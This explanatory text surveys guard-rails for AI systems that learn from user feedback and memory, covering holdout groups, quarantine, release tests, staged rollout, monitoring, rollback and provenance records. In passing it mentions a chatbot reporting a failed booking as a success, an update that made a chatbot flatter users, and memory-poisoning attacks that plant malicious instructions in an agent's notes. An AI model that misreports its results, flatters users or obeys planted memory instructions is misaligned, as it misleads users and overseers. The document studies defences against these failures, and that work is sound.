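The best evidence comes from a source the system didn't influence, such as a program that runs the code, a database that shows whether a booking exists, or an expert who hasn't seen the users' ratings. The source's errors should be unrelated to the errors it is meant to catch (the error-independence condition). If two checks each miss 20% of bad changes and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of bad changes get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% get past both, the same as with one check.

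When Tang and colleagues had a language model judge an agent's new lessons instead of testing them, the share of saved lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 9.4%.

Outside evidence can catch errors that every user would miss, such as a failed booking that the chatbot reported as a success. But it only catches errors in what it measures. Running a program won't reveal that the explanation beside it is condescending, and the experts who graded Baidu's results may have preferred different pages than the people searching did. Human experts are also expensive, so most developers can afford to have them check only a sample of their data.

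### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random share of people whom a system deliberately treats differently to learn what happens without its influence. In medicine, for example, doctors can use a score called ASPRE to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure, and give aspirin to women at high risk.

If 20% of women with certain test results would develop pre-eclampsia without treatment, and aspirin halves the risk, then only 10% would develop it once the score led doctors to treat them all. Because the old score worked, a new score trained on these records would put their risk at 10%, and doctors might stop giving them aspirin.

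*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes training each new score on a random group of patients for whom doctors don't calculate the old one. These patients still get ordinary care. Training on patients who had a score but went untreated wouldn't be enough, because doctors may have had reasons for not treating them.

Patients in the holdout group are at a disadvantage because their doctors have less information about who needs aspirin. The researchers argue that the alternative is worse because it gives everyone else a less accurate score. Under their assumptions, a well-chosen group keeps total harm from growing faster than *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *N* is the number of patients. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total harm, so the harm per patient halves.

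The random swaps that search engines use to measure position bias work in much the same way.

Holdout groups can also show whether many small changes have helped overall. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* describes keeping a small share of users on a version without the changes, then comparing them with everyone else. This avoids adding up the apparent gains from separate A/B tests, since some of those gains may be due to luck or may not last.

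Following a test group for longer can reverse the result of a short test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes one such case at Facebook. A random group of users got a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula meant to hold back content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active.

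Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months might not have been long enough to catch the Facebook reversal. The experts also said reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content, and a chatbot's flattery arguably belongs in that category.

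Holdout groups are expensive to maintain, and they may keep people on a worse product for months. They also show only the effects the company measures. If flattery kept people coming back for years, a holdout group that tracked only visits would make flattery look like an improvement.

Keeping the group separate can be difficult too. If its version of the system trains on everyone's data, it can pick up the errors the company wanted to keep out. If it trains only on the group's own data, it may perform differently just because it has less data. Sigerson and colleagues list evaluating systems that keep changing during an experiment as an open problem.

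### Quarantine

A quarantine keeps a new lesson, rating or model out of normal use until it passes some checks. The delay gives the developer time to notice a burst of suspicious votes or discover that a lesson works only in the situation it came from.

The choice of tests matters, especially when there are few. Tang and colleagues compared random test cases with cases designed to expose each lesson's likely weaknesses. With about eight cases per lesson, the targeted ones found roughly twice as many bad lessons. Combining several kinds of targeted cases worked better than using only cases near the edge of a rule or only old tasks that the rule might spoil.

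Quarantine can also help when a memory mixes true and false information. *memorywire* (2026) tested ways to clean an agent's memory after an attack. None of the automatic methods could remove a malicious instruction from a genuine note without also losing the genuine part, so the tool sets such notes aside for a person to review.

A quarantine misses errors that its tests don't trigger, including a false claim that nobody thinks to ask about. It also slows learning. Lam and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and speed, because an agent that checks each memory before saving it takes longer to respond or learn.

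The delay is a particular problem for Cursor, which wants to train each update on reactions to the latest version. At one release every five hours, holding back feedback for a day would mean training on reactions to a version about five releases old. Cursor could instead test each new model for longer before releasing it, but it would then release fewer updates.

### Release tests

A release test compares a new version with the current one before most users receive it. How many trials it needs depends mainly on the size of the fall that the developer wants to detect. If the current version succeeds with probability *p* and the fall is *d*, a common rule of thumb for the number of trials per version is

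*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

To detect a fall from 90% to 89%, this gives 16 × 0.09 / 0.0001 = 14,400 trials for each version. It assumes the usual 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size) and 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one). A fuller formula gives about 14,750.

Detecting a five-point fall takes fewer than 700 trials per version, but detecting a 0.1-point fall takes about 1.4 million. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so they can reveal a serious failure but not a small decline. Running the same 100 tasks 144 times doesn't solve this, because the result still depends on those 100 tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks helps, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

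The trials must also measure the behaviour that might go wrong. OpenAI could have tested its model on many mathematics problems without finding out that it flattered people. Tests of old abilities are useful because a developer can collect them automatically from past successes. When Tang and colleagues removed such tests from their system, the average loss on tasks the agent could already do rose from 1.3% to 5.2%.

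### Small losses that add up

A company that releases a version every five hours makes 144 updates in 30 days. If each update lowers the model's success rate by 0.1 percentage points, a rate of 90% falls to 75.6% over those 30 days.

Testing each version only against the one before it would probably miss this decline. With 14,400 trials per version, the tests would flag only about seven of the 144 updates as worse, and chance alone would produce about four such flags if nothing had changed. Even if the company blocked all seven, nearly the whole decline would remain.

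Comparing new versions with a fixed old one would reveal the problem much sooner. After ten updates, or about two days, the new version would be one point worse, and the same number of trials would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the drop. After 20 updates, the drop would be almost impossible to miss.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studied this kind of decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. A drug trial may accept a new treatment that is only slightly worse than the existing one, and a series of such decisions can lead to a much worse treatment. In the paper's simulations of medical software, performance often gradually declined under simple approval rules. The paper also proposed rules that limit the rate of bad approvals over time.

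Comparing a model only with a fixed baseline can hide a recent decline. If the model improves by five points in the first fortnight and loses them in the second, it will look no worse than the original. The developer should therefore also compare it with the best version so far, running both on the same current tasks because an old score of 90% may have come from easier requests.

Some gradual changes also don't affect the success rate. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) measured how the range of things each person consumed changed as recommender systems learned from their users' choices. The range shrank over time with every system and dataset it tested. When more people adopted the recommendations, the range started at a different level but still declined. A developer who compared only today's recommendations with yesterday's could easily miss the decline.

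### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal problems that staff didn't think to test for, while limiting how many people they affect.

OpenAI expanded its flattering update from a small trial to everyone in about a day. If it had paused at 1% of its 500 million weekly users, about 5 million people would have been exposed. The smaller group would also have produced fewer complaints, so OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem.

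The first stage must be large to reveal rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the failure happens at least once. Someone must also recognise it among all the other conversations.

Staged releases can be too short as well as too small. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to a social media ranking may take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. Short tests also include too many of the most active users and may miss people who don't visit during the test. Volunteers who sign up for early versions are probably even less typical.

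If the new version is good, waiting delays the improvement for the other users. The delay matters little for a change in tone but could matter a lot for a fix to a security fault, so one schedule won't suit every update.

### Monitoring

Monitoring continues after release, when a company has far more data than any test could provide. Jackson and colleagues caught Composer's falling edit rate this way.

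Agents can monitor individual memories too. In Tang and colleagues' system, the agent stops using a lesson that too often fails to produce its expected result. Without this monitoring, lessons failed in 10.6% of later uses instead of 3.1%. The agent's success rate on web tasks fell only from 39.8% to 39.0%, so someone watching that rate alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

Monitoring finds errors only in what it tracks, and only after they have reached users. Tracking more things also causes more false alarms. If a company checks 100 unrelated measures every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about five a day. Staff who keep investigating harmless alarms may start to ignore the real ones. A company can require stronger evidence before an alarm goes off, but it will then detect small changes later.

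### Rollback

Rollback limits the damage when the other guard-rails have failed. It is useful in an emergency because nobody has to understand the cause of an error before using it. Its main weakness is that restoring an old version also removes good changes made since, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its flattering model.

Agents' memories should be easier to repair selectively, but the survey *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. It distinguishes between restoring a stored fact, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an action outside the system, such as a payment. Very few systems can undo outside actions. An agent can delete the false note that led it to pay an invoice, but only the recipient or the bank can return the money.

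*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs in 150 cases where a bad memory had caused an agent to give a wrong answer. The agents helped with shopping, travel and customer support. For every method, the bad memories were identified in advance. The researchers checked whether the repaired agent gave the right answer, then asked again in a fresh session to see whether the error returned. The third column below combines both results.

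| Repair | Right answer after the repair | Still right when asked again | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory that the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace the error and redo only the affected steps | 85.3% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
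| Trace the error but redo nearly all the steps | 84.0% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

The researchers' own method, in the fourth row, fixed the most answers at first. But 26.6% of the errors it fixed came back, so it did slightly worse than the language model's repairs when the agent had to answer again. Redoing nearly all the steps gave the most lasting repairs, at about four times the cost. A company might reasonably choose a cheaper repair for a restaurant suggestion and the expensive one for a customer's refund.

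Out-of-date memories caused most of the problems. When the agent should already have deleted or updated the bad memory, the error returned in 78.1% of the cases that the method had apparently fixed.

### Records of where changes came from

Deleting a bad memory may leave behind other things the agent based on it. For example, an agent that wrongly saved that a shop accepts returns for 90 days may have since used the 90-day figure in a summary of the shop's policies and a template for letters to customers. Both will still contain the error after somebody deletes the original note.

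To find these descendants, the agent has to record what it uses each time it makes a decision or saves something new. Wang and colleagues' method follows these records forward from the bad memory. It keeps a later claim if the agent also had independent evidence for it, such as the shop's website, and otherwise removes or redoes it. Discarding everything that came later would be easier but would also throw away unrelated work.

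The experiment doesn't show how well the method removes memories that inherited an error. Of 143 saved memories that might have inherited one, the method kept 141 because they had other support, and it quarantined none. The rule for support was also lenient. One good source for a travel plan's destination was enough to keep the entire plan, including its budget.

Records of origin can also help after an attack. In *memorywire*'s tests, deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best of seven methods, with a recovery score of 0.64. Programs that looked for suspicious wording scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, because the false statements looked ordinary. The paper was testing its own tool, but the explanation is plausible, since a false returns policy doesn't need to contain any strange words.

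This works less well if the false information came from a trusted source, or if the agent never recorded the source. Records can't be added reliably later, so a developer has to start keeping them before knowing whether they will be useful. Even with records, an agent may have sent copies to places the developer can't search. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that a repair report list which descendants were found and tested, and which places couldn't be searched.

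For a retrained model, the equivalent is a log of which ratings went into each version. A developer who discovers false votes can use it to find the version to go back to, but still has to repeat all the later training.

### When guard-rails are too strict

Rejecting every change would keep a system from learning errors, but also from learning anything else. Lam and colleagues call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. When Tang and colleagues varied how strictly their agent screened new lessons, very cautious settings let through little harm but gave much smaller improvements.

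Many flawed lessons are worth repairing. One of Tang and colleagues' agents learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a user said "reschedule". The rule raised the agent's score by 10.4 points on the intended tasks but failed three of 16 harder tests, for instance when the user wanted a second event. After the agent limited the rule to cases with exactly one matching event and a clear request to change its time, the rule passed all 16 tests and still raised the score by 7.6 points. Without such repairs, the agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.1%, a larger drop than when the researchers removed the tests of old abilities.

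Whether a stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. For example, if 800 of 1,000 user corrections are true and 200 are false, a loose filter might accept 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, while a strict filter might accept 50% and 5%.

| Filter | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 760 | 40 |
| Strict | 400 | 10 |

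The strict filter avoids 30 errors but loses 360 true corrections. It is better only if a false correction does more than 12 times as much harm as a true one does good. That may be true of advice about medicines, but probably not of a museum's opening hours. Good rollback strengthens the case for the loose filter, because an error the developer can undo in an hour does less harm than one that lasts for months.

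Discarding people's feedback can also make a loop less stable. When people supply half of the new examples, Taori and Hashimoto's limit on accumulated bias is twice the bias that one round of training adds. If a filter removes half of the people's examples, the limit rises to three times that bias, so the filter must remove enough bad data to offset the increase.

Filters may also keep making the same mistake if nobody can correct them. *Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in Relevance Feedback* (Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues, 2016) simulated users who rated documents while searching and were wrong about 10% of the time. At each step, the system showed the user one rating that looked doubtful to check. When users corrected the wrong ratings and confirmed the right ones, the results came close to those of a system that had been told which ratings to ignore.

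When users corrected the wrong ratings but didn't confirm the right ones, the system kept selecting the same correct rating to check, and it did worse than a simpler system that picked ratings at random. A filter for chatbot feedback could get stuck similarly if it repeatedly rejected an unusual but true correction and never learned that it was true.

A developer can estimate how many true corrections the filter rejects by checking a random sample of its rejections. If 60 out of 200 rejected corrections are true, then probably about 30% of all rejected corrections are true, give or take six percentage points. The sample has to be random because checking only the most convincing-looking rejections would miss true corrections that sound wrong.
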